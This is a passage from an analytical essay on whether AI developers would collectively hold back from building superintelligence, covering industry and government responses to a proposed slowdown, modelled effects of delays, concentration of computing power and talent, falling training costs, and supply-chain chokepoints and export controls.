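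Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which makes it possible to verify a slowdown but does not slow anything down. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

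Altman agreed within hours and said that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also gave his support. Musk endorsed the call, but according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would protect the public from a dangerous product, but a company could still build superintelligence and keep it to itself.

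Zuckerberg refused to join calls for a coordinated approach. He wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely and "the ability to take its own actions", according to the Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking anyone else to do the same. He also said that companies should put serving people ahead of racing towards self-improving AI, so he can't be counted as a declared enthusiast for AI++. But he made Meta's pace depend on its own judgement of what is safe. If he judged the next step safe while every other firm had stopped, nothing in his statement suggests that Meta would stop too. This is the published position closest to the fifth firm's, provided that Meta can build superintelligence at all.

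*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, thinks AI companies should "run as fast as they can". His view is unsurprising, since Nvidia sells chips to these companies.

OpenAI has since proposed a more specific joint limit. Pachocki suggested that developers commit to common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and not cross them until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to reach an agreed milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think this would help, though less than other measures, and warn that companies could game the metric. Rivals' behaviour could also weaken OpenAI's commitments. According to 80,000 Hours, the company changed its safety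 framework in 2025 so that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones, which means one careless firm could make a more careful one willing.

### The American and Chinese governments

Donald Trump rejected a slowdown. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". He also said that the United States already had guardrails and that casting doubt on AI would benefit China. Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said that people should be "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law. Amodei had asked for such an exemption so that rivals could coordinate. The government therefore would not order the companies to slow down, and it might prosecute them if they agreed with each other to do so.

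The Chinese Foreign Ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as fearmongering, according to The Brussels Times. Accounts differ on who called it a "Cold War playbook". The Brussels Times attributes the phrase to the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, while Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes it to Xi Jinping. The newspaper seems the likelier source, since it made the same complaint at greater length, accusing Washington of trying to hold back China's development and keep a monopoly on the most advanced AI. When Xi visited Washington, the two governments agreed on a hotline for AI emergencies but did not agree to slow down.

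The Chinese response is weak evidence that China would refuse a slowdown on equal terms. Amodei had paired his call with tighter controls on chip exports to China, and wanted democracies to keep their lead as large as possible. A government could reject that package and still accept equal terms, but China has not said that it would.

Amodei's own willingness to slow down depends on China too. He argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lead at about six or seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow closely behind American ones. Chinese developers learn from American models and copy methods that American firms have shown to work, so they would have less to copy if American firms slowed down.

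Suppose the lead is six months and American firms work at half speed for a year. If China keeps to full speed, it makes twelve months of progress to America's six, and the lead is gone. If China slows to three quarters speed because it has less to copy, it makes nine months of progress, and America is still three months ahead. Amodei's condition therefore permits a longer slowdown than the size of the lead suggests, though hardly the "many years" that Lifland thinks necessary.

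Zilan Qian, a researcher on Chinese AI, doubts that any lead over China would be enough for the United States to slow down. When she asked people in Washington how large the lead had to be, none had a clear answer. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she argues that the required lead depends more on fear of China than on measurements. If she is right, the United States is willing to slow down only on a condition that nobody has defined.

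### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to his explanation, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as people intend, and better protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. No incident had prompted the decision. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if the company was not satisfied by January. Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

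This is better evidence than a pledge, because Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals. Tech Trenches raises several doubts. Nobody outside the company saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The company had already told investors in its October share listing documents that it was delaying pretraining by more than a month. It also kept releasing products, with new models in September and early November. The blogger still believes that Anthropic changed its schedule in some way, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The October filing therefore makes the delay more credible, even if it makes the November announcement less impressive.

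Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that in the group's model of AI progress, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That is about 6 per cent of the delay, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

Either of two things could explain that. Anthropic's own research continues, so the company may reach the dangerous level only slightly later than it would have. Or its rivals may get there first. Let d be the number of days by which Anthropic's own arrival slips, and ℓ the number of days by which it would otherwise have beaten the next developer. If the delay does not affect the rivals' speed, the first arrival anywhere slips by

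min(d, ℓ)

If Anthropic led its rivals by 60 days and stopped all its research for 42, superintelligence would first arrive 42 days later than it otherwise would have. If Anthropic led by 20 days, a rival would get there first, and the delay would be only 20 days. If Anthropic was not in the lead, there would be no delay.

Rivals alone could reduce the effect to two or three days only if Anthropic's lead were that short. That is possible, but Lifland points to the other explanation, Anthropic's own continuing research, when he describes the measure as delaying a pretraining run "while not stopping R&D". Besides pretraining, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts experiments and running AI systems as work on capabilities, and Anthropic can continue both with its existing models. The published median is not enough to calculate an exact split between the two causes, but Anthropic's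 own research probably accounts for most of the 39 or 40 missing days. Rivals would matter much more if Anthropic stopped that research too.

If Lifland is right, Anthropic gives up less ground than "very substantial" suggests, and the delay is weaker evidence of reluctance. Anthropic has made other sacrifices. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that it is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Amodei has said that it held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI also paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. It then released Astra, although outside testers had told the company they could not determine whether the model was safe.

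Waiting before *using* a model has a larger modelled effect than waiting before training one. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Lifland's group modelled both. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also models both, using the group's model of the period in which AI accelerates its own development.

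| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
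| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |

The waits have more effect because they apply to each new model, so the lost time adds up. The companies' own research limits even these measures more than the lead over China does because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two". The 60-day wait, which no company has yet adopted, would gain about four months.

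## How concentrated computing power and talent limit the number of capable developers

How much one company's delay matters depends on who else can continue in the meantime. Similarly, for collective disinclination to work, only the developers capable of building superintelligence have to refrain, and there may not be many of them.

Nobody knows how much computing power or money superintelligence will take, so any count of capable developers relies on a proxy. The obvious proxy is the number of organisations that train the most advanced models or follow closely behind. The true number is zero if superintelligence takes far more than any of them can gather within the period, but it could be far higher than a list of famous companies suggests if superintelligence takes much less than they have.

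### Who uses the chips

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, estimates how much computing power five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. The shares in the last column assume a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, the reference figure in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

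| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90 per cent range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | 4% |

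Together the five use about 38 per cent. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and advertisements, serve cloud customers or run smaller developers' models. In theory, those other chips could equip about sixteen more developers the size of SpaceXAI, if their owners wanted to use them that way.

Ownership of computing power is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the computing power they use. A developer can therefore become capable without buying chips, and a company with no interest in superintelligence can supply a developer that is interested in it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, one of xAI's data centres in Memphis, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion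 a year. If a reluctant developer stopped training, the chips it had been using might go to a more willing one.

If building superintelligence takes at least some share s of the world's computing power at one time, no more than 1/s developers can be capable of it at once. A requirement of 10 per cent would allow at most ten developers, and 25 per cent at most four. On the median estimates, only OpenAI has more than 10 per cent, and Google DeepMind has slightly less than that.

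If the requirement is a fixed amount of computing power, though, the limit on the number of developers rises every year. If each developer needed one million H100-equivalents, the world's working chips could have supplied 16 at the end of 2025. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled that year, and if it triples again, it could supply 48.

### The United States and China

Of the AI computing power added since 2022, 72 per cent has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's figure includes the chips it makes itself. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

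Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about two million, slightly more than OpenAI was using. No Chinese company comes close to OpenAI's supply, but a government that pooled every chip in the country would have matched it. China could therefore have several capable developers, one or none, depending partly on whether the state would pool the chips.

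If states are the developers that matter, this distribution supports Roussel and colleagues' two-player model. It is a poor guide if firms decide for themselves, because most leading firms are in one of the two countries and their government has declined to make them slow down.

### What a training run costs

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman et al., 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On that trend, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives a faster growth rate of 3.5-fold a year.

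Public estimates for individual models show slower growth than that. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's database, puts the most expensive training run in the hundreds of millions of dollars as of July 2026, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. That is only a doubling each year. The database covers only some models, and companies seldom publish what a run cost, so the true maximum is probably higher. Growth has also been uneven. GPT-5 took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*.

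Developers also spend less computing power on the final training run than on the rest of their research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared spending at three companies and found that most of it paid for experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released.

| Company | Spending on research computing | Share for final runs |
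|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The cost of "a frontier training run" is therefore only a tenth to a quarter of what the original developer spent. Whether a newcomer must also pay for the rest depends on how much it can copy. Denain and Wu expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs, since they can skip experiments that others have already done. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question.

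The leaders' budgets have grown sharply. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026. It expects to spend $121 billion on computing for research in 2028, according to Investor.bg's *Какво се крие зад финансите на OpenAI и Anthropic преди предстоящите IPO-та*, which cites documents obtained by the Wall Street Journal. If final training runs still took a tenth of that $121 billion, they would cost about $12 billion in total.

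A newcomer that wanted to own its equipment would need about $38 billion up front for a one-gigawatt data centre, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and building it would take about two years. Few organisations other than the largest technology companies and some governments have that much to spend on a project that might fail.

### How far behind the followers are

Chinese companies publish many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run or modify the model. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its index of capabilities. Epoch AI compares this 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so the same gap in points can convert to different numbers of months.

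How far open models lag behind the leading ones also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post covering 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Public tests probably understate the lag, since developers can tune a model to them. For hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months.

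Closed Chinese models may be even closer to the best American ones. On a leaderboard where users vote between two models' answers, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese one, from ByteDance, scored 1,464, according to The Next Web's (2026) summary of Stanford University's annual AI report. On the usual scale for such ratings, users would prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. But votes on everyday answers are weak evidence about who could automate AI research.

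These sources give several possible counts of the organisations at or near the frontier:

| Test | Organisations | Number |
|---|---|---|
| At least a million H100-equivalents in use at the end of 2025 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic; Meta on the line | 3 or 4 |
| Among the five largest known users of computing power | The same four and SpaceXAI | 5 |
| A model within 10 points of the best in spring 2026 | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai | at least 7 |
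| Any of these, or a widely used or highly rated Chinese model | All of the above, with ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi | about 13 |

The last row draws on Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), which lists the makers of the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI systems. All five were Chinese. Popularity there depends partly on price, so Tencent and Xiaomi have the weakest case for inclusion.

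If each developer independently had a 5 per cent chance of building superintelligence, the probability that all of them would refrain would be 0.86 with three developers and 0.51 with thirteen. Two people may therefore agree about how reluctant developers are, yet one may think unanimous restraint likely and the other give it about even odds, only because they disagree about which companies to count.

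Over several years, the longer list seems the better guide, because a developer ten months behind can still finish in that time. However, the followers' position depends on having someone to follow. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power can make up the difference. They can invent better methods or copy the leaders' methods, but the leaders can do both too, and have more chips for experiments. They can also train on the outputs of the leaders' models (distillation), which the essay judges the most useful of the three. Distillation might shrink a tenfold disadvantage by a factor of several, but probably wouldn't remove it.

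If the leading developers stopped, their followers would have little left to copy and would have to run their own experiments with much less computing power. This weakens the claim that one willing developer is enough, because a company that looks capable while others lead might not be capable alone. But this dependence holds followers back only if the leaders stop or keep what they build to themselves.

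### How many people could do it

There seems to be no public count of the people who could lead a frontier training run. The three American firms with the most signatories to the July letter have about 26,000 employees on LinkedIn, but most do other work, and the number who could lead one must be far smaller.

People who can develop frontier models are expensive to employ. Staff accounted for 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, according to Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*. Epoch AI also reports that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and that the difference is still about twofold after adjusting for prices. The richest firms also hire researchers away from their rivals, so talent tends to concentrate at the firms with the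 most chips.

AI talent is not concentrated only in the United States. More than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's R1, the model that alarmed American investors in early 2025, had never left China to study or work, according to a Stanford analysis that TIME cites. Denying those researchers American jobs or university places would not have stopped them from learning to build it.

People also take what they know to new employers or start their own companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI before starting Safe Superintelligence. Two cases don't establish how often people leave, but Anthropic's growth shows how much one departure can matter. Its founders left largely because they were worried about safety, and in doing so they created another capable developer, which was among the three largest users of computing power within five years.

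Other developers can sometimes reproduce an advance without hiring anyone who worked on it. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several companies followed with their own within months, sometimes using several times less computing power. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* describes this as a cycle in which one laboratory moves ahead and the rest work out what it did.

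Knowledge is therefore a less durable limit on the number of developers than chips, because two companies can use the same idea at once but not the same chip. At the start of one of these cycles, though, only one organisation may know how to take the next step. If the step to superintelligence came then, the number of capable developers would be smaller than any of the counts in the table.

### Fewer developers have to agree

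Concentration weakens the argument that one willing developer is enough, most obviously because fewer developers have to refrain. It also makes an agreement easier to reach and to check. Four developers form six pairs whose members might distrust each other, while forty form 780. With only four, the head of each company can know the other three personally and notice when a rival's best researchers stop publishing or a new data centre appears.

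Big data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI tracks them from satellite images and building permits, without their owners' cooperation. Such monitoring can show that a developer has the computing power to train a large model, but it can't easily show how the developer is using it, because the same chips can serve customers and most research computing goes to experiments that don't resemble one long training run. A small group of developers could provide the missing information by admitting inspectors, but inspecting forty developers would take far more work.

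When there are few developers, each can also better foresee the consequences of its choice. A company with three rivals can expect all of them to find out and respond if it starts building superintelligence, while a company with thirty-nine might reasonably hope to go unnoticed, or suspect that another has already started.

### The few that remain are keener

The process that limits the number of capable developers also favours willing ones, since companies that doubt the project seldom spend billions on becoming capable. Suppose, for illustration, that one organisation in twenty is eager and has a 0.5 chance of building superintelligence once it can, while the rest are cautious and have a 0.01 chance. The probability that five organisations drawn at random would all refrain is 0.84. But if an eager organisation is twenty times as likely as a cautious one to gather the necessary resources,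 about half of the capable developers will be eager, and the probability that five capable developers all refrain falls to 0.22. It would take 43 organisations drawn at random to reach a probability that low.

It is hard to tell how strong the selection is. Google and Meta paid for most of their chips with advertising money and use many of them to choose what people see, so their ability to develop advanced AI is partly a by-product of that business. OpenAI and Anthropic had no such business and raised their money to develop advanced AI. Selection should therefore be strongest among the dedicated laboratories, although Anthropic's delay and its support for a joint slowdown show that a company founded to build advanced AI can still have reservations.

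Spending on this scale may also change a developer's incentives after it has become capable. OpenAI expects to burn through $85 billion in 2028, and investors who cover losses like that are hoping for something extraordinary. But the same documents also give reason to think it could afford to stop. Investor.bg reports that OpenAI would make a small operating profit this year without the cost of computing power for research, so its losses come from training. It could probably survive a halt for as long as customers kept paying for its existing models, and they would keep paying for longer if its competitors halted too.

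Concentration also removes the need for partners. Suppose that superintelligence took a million H100-equivalents and no organisation had more than 100,000. A willing developer would have to recruit at least nine others, and widespread reluctance would make that difficult, since each could obstruct the project by declining to join. A developer that already had the million could begin without anyone else's agreement. Concentration therefore makes it easier to satisfy the reply's durability premise, which dispersed resources would threaten.

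The balance between these effects depends on what the reluctant majority of developers does. If each firm only makes its own decisions, one eager firm among four is enough to defeat the others' reluctance. If the reluctant firms negotiate and carry out inspections, which is easier with so few developers, concentration could help them considerably. Suppliers and employees could help too, since even the largest developer depends on them.

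### When the price of entry falls

The number of developers able to build superintelligence may not stay small. Suppose the first training run able to produce it costs $10 billion, which only four developers can afford, and the cost of repeating it falls by two-thirds each year. Suppose also that the number of capable developers rises to forty over four years, and that each has a single, independent 5 per cent chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead would then be about 87 per cent with forty developers, compared with about 19 per cent with four.

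| Years after the first run becomes possible | Cost | Capable developers | Chance that all refrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 billion | 4 | 0.81 |
| 1 | $3.3 billion | 7 | 0.70 |
| 2 | $1.1 billion | 13 | 0.51 |
| 3 | $370 million | 22 | 0.32 |
| 4 | $120 million | 40 | 0.13 |

The number forty is an assumption, but fairly small companies could afford the final run. Z.ai and MiniMax each spent between $140 million and $220 million on research computing in a year. At their usual ratio of final-run to research spending, a single $120 million final run would imply a research budget of roughly $500 million to $1 billion, which neither had. They could afford the run if they were repeating a known method and could skip most of the experiments.

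Better chips alone would not cut the cost threefold a year. Chip performance per dollar has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, and at that rate the $10 billion run would still cost about $2 billion after four years. Better training methods would have to provide a further twofold saving each year. Some estimates of that saving are far larger. The forum post *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues that the computing power needed to match a capability someone else has already reached may fall about sixtyfold a year. If so, the run would cost under $200 million after one year.

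Comparisons between individual models make a fast decline plausible, though they don't confirm that exact rate. In Epoch AI's table, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 scores about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out three months earlier and took about eight times as much computing power to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly outscores xAI's Grok 4, which came out half a year earlier and took about 86 times as much. The second comparison exaggerates the general trend, because Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size and the estimate of its computing power is speculative. DeepSeek and Moonshot could also learn from what Anthropic and xAI had done.

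These figures are for training. The price of using a model of a given ability has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. This mostly means that more people can afford to be customers, though such numbers are sometimes cited as evidence that building advanced AI is becoming cheap. Buying answers for a fraction of a cent doesn't give a firm the ability to train the system that produces them. The price of use affects the cost of training only where a developer uses cheap models to write code, run experiments or produce training data for its next model.

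### When the frontier keeps getting dearer

One objection to this illustration is that frontier training runs have become more expensive every year. If a frontier run costs $1 billion today and the cost grows 3.5-fold annually, a frontier run in four years would cost about $150 billion. Very few organisations could pay for that, so fewer developers would remain at the frontier, even as older models became cheap to copy.

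Both trends are real. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls over time, while the cost of reaching the highest level so far rises. Superintelligence belongs to the second category until someone can build it. After that, it is a fixed level, and the cost of reaching it should start to fall.

The objection is therefore good as far as the first opportunity is concerned. When superintelligence first becomes possible, perhaps only two or three developers will be able to attempt it. But suppose that they all refrain. The frontier is then no longer moving away from the others, because its cost was rising only while the leaders were pushing it forward. Let X be the cost at the time of the first opportunity, b a follower's budget, f the factor by which the cost falls each year, and g the factor by which the budget grows. The follower can afford superintelligence after

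ln(X/b) / ln(f × g)

years. With a tenth of the necessary budget, no growth and a threefold annual fall in cost, that is 2.1 years. If the follower's budget grows 3.5-fold a year, as the leaders' training costs have, it is about one year. A follower with a hundredth of the budget would need 4.2 years or about two. Restraint among the leaders thus has to spread to the followers quickly or become unanimous in a much larger group.

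This conclusion depends on f staying high, and the leaders' restraint could lower f. With nobody at the frontier to copy, f might fall towards the 1.49 that better chips provide. At that rate, the follower with a tenth of the budget and no growth would need nearly six years. Even the chips might improve more slowly if their best customers stopped buying. But leaders who refrain from building superintelligence could still publish research or release slightly weaker models, which would keep the cost falling for everyone else.

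The leading AI companies could also keep chips scarce. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026 because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. In Epoch AI's simple projection, two companies that together start with 20 per cent of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total have about 80 per cent within five years. Newcomers would then have to compete for the rest, however little a training run cost in theory.

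Growth at that pace would be hard to sustain. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, nearly 1 per cent of the world's economic output. Once the leading laboratories use most of the available chips, they can grow only as fast as the total supply. Keeping up fourfold annual growth would then mean more than doubling spending on chips and data centres every year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that a lack of finance is unlikely to stop the leaders soon. If they slow down within a few years, however, the followers could catch up and the number of capable developers could rise.

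The leaders might prevent that by using their best models to speed up their research. Epoch AI thinks the speedup may already be noticeable and will probably matter much more within a few years. A laboratory that kept such models to itself could widen its lead over a rival with the same number of chips, leaving perhaps one or two capable developers instead of forty.

Later entrants may also differ in willingness. Only a determined organisation would pay $10 billion to enter, but at $120 million even companies and universities with a mild interest can afford it. If the original four developers each had a 0.05 chance of building superintelligence and the 36 newcomers each had only a 0.01 chance, the probability that all forty refrained would be 0.57, compared with 0.13 in the illustration. However, cheap entry also admits small groups that answer to no board, investors or regulator, and one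 such group with a high chance of going ahead would matter more than dozens of mildly interested universities.

Open weights could increase the number of capable developers much more suddenly than any fall in training costs could. If a developer released the weights of a system able to improve AI without human help, anyone with enough chips to run it could try to continue from there without paying for the original training. In 2025 Epoch found that models small enough to run on a consumer's own computer matched the best models from a year or less earlier, so the number of people able to try might be very large. Whether this happens depends on companies' policies on releasing weights, which have changed before. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta later moved towards closed ones. Baidu moved from closed to open models after the success of DeepSeek's R1.

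## Suppliers, staff and governments that can stop a willing developer

A training run needs chips, electricity and people, however cheap it becomes, and most developers get these from somebody else. One willing developer is enough to defeat collective disinclination only if nobody stops it before it finishes. Suppliers, employees and governments can all stop it, even if it remains willing.

### One reluctant supplier and ten developers

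A chokepoint supplier provides a necessary input that no developer can replace within the period. If such suppliers exist, superintelligence requires the consent of all of them as well as at least one willing developer. A single reluctant chokepoint supplier can therefore prevent superintelligence, whereas reluctance among developers prevents it only if it is unanimous.

Suppose that ten developers each have an independent 0.1 chance of being willing, so that at least one is willing with probability 0.65. If they all depend on a single supplier, which refuses half the time whatever the developers want, the chance that a willing developer gets what it needs is

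0.65 × 0.5 ≈ 0.33

To achieve the same by persuading developers, campaigners would have to reduce each one's chance from 0.10 to about 0.04.

If three suppliers each controlled a different necessary input and each refused half the time, the chance would fall to 0.08. But if two suppliers sold the same input, both would have to refuse to block the developer, and the chance would be 0.49. With five such suppliers it would be 0.63, almost as high as with no refusals. Suppliers of the same input are in the same position as developers, because if one is willing, the others can't stop the project by refusing.

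These figures assume that the supplier's choice is independent of the developers' choices. A supplier might instead refuse because of the same evidence that makes developers hold back, so that it refuses when its refusal is least needed. Depending on how the choices are related, the 0.33 could be anything from 0.15 to 0.50. The supplier also has to keep refusing. If it had a 10 per cent chance each year of giving in, it would hold out for ten years with probability 0.35.

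A chokepoint supplier's veto is an example of what Bostrom and colleagues call spoiling, the reverse of the unilateralist's curse. They illustrate it with a Norse myth in which the goddess Hel will release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world weeps for him, but one giantess refuses and he has to stay. In their model, if four chokepoint suppliers cared only about the common good and superintelligence had a true value of −1, at least one would almost certainly refuse. If the true value were +1, at least one would still refuse by mistake about half the time. Real suppliers also care about their sales, which makes refusal much less likely in both cases.

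### From lithography machines to data centres

Making an AI chip starts with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuits on silicon. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Chip manufacturers use these machines to make processors designed by other firms. The largest manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes Nvidia's chips. Samsung and Intel can make advanced chips too, but probably not enough to replace TSMC within a few years. AI chips also need very fast memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

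Nvidia is the leading seller of finished AI chips, but developers have alternatives. Google designs its own chips. The Chinese company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on another type of specialised chip, and researchers who examined the model found no trace of Nvidia hardware. Data centres are the least concentrated part of the supply chain, since a developer that one owner turns away can rent from another or build its own.

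ASML comes closest to being a chokepoint, but a refusal to sell would take effect slowly. If it stopped selling EUV machines tomorrow, TSMC would go on making chips with the ones it has. ASML could have a faster effect by refusing to maintain the machines it has already sold. IO+ reports that without this maintenance, the share of usable chips produced by Chinese factories would fall within 12 to 18 months. A data-centre owner could cut off a developer in a day, but the developer might find another data centre within months.

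### What export controls have achieved

The United States has used these chokepoints since 2022 to hold back China, but nobody has yet used them to stop superintelligence everywhere. ASML has shipped no EUV machines to China, and Nvidia is not allowed to sell its Blackwell chips or the newer Rubin ones there. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence is the H200, two generations behind Rubin, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending his government's policy, but several Chinese developers seem to have kept using American chips that they were not allowed to buy, which gives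 his claim some support.

The best evidence of this comes from the models themselves. Before training starts, a computer fills a model with random numbers, in a pattern that depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of the pattern survive training. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* searched published models for these traces and found that six models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group, all released since April 2026, matched Blackwell chips. The method was right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. It identifies the chip that produced the starting numbers, which probably also did the training.

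If so, each training run needed roughly 500 to 3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months, and the controls had not kept chips on that scale from four leading Chinese developers. But the newest models that the researchers could read from Alibaba, Z.ai, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched the older Hopper generation, so the controls may have delayed some developers more than others. Mahadik (2026) points out in *How Nvidia's export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that the findings also cast doubt on the idea that China is catching up, if its leading developers still depend on Nvidia.

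The fingerprints cannot show where the chips were, and the developers may have rented them abroad. An October 2023 US rule prohibited exporting advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not expressly mention renting. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips as companies there built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

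A new rule closed much of this gap on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Blackwell chips are faster than H100s, so on Unemployment Labs' central estimates, all the training runs it identified would exceed the limit. The president of Tencent said the rule "sets everyone back in China", though it is too recent for anyone to measure how far.

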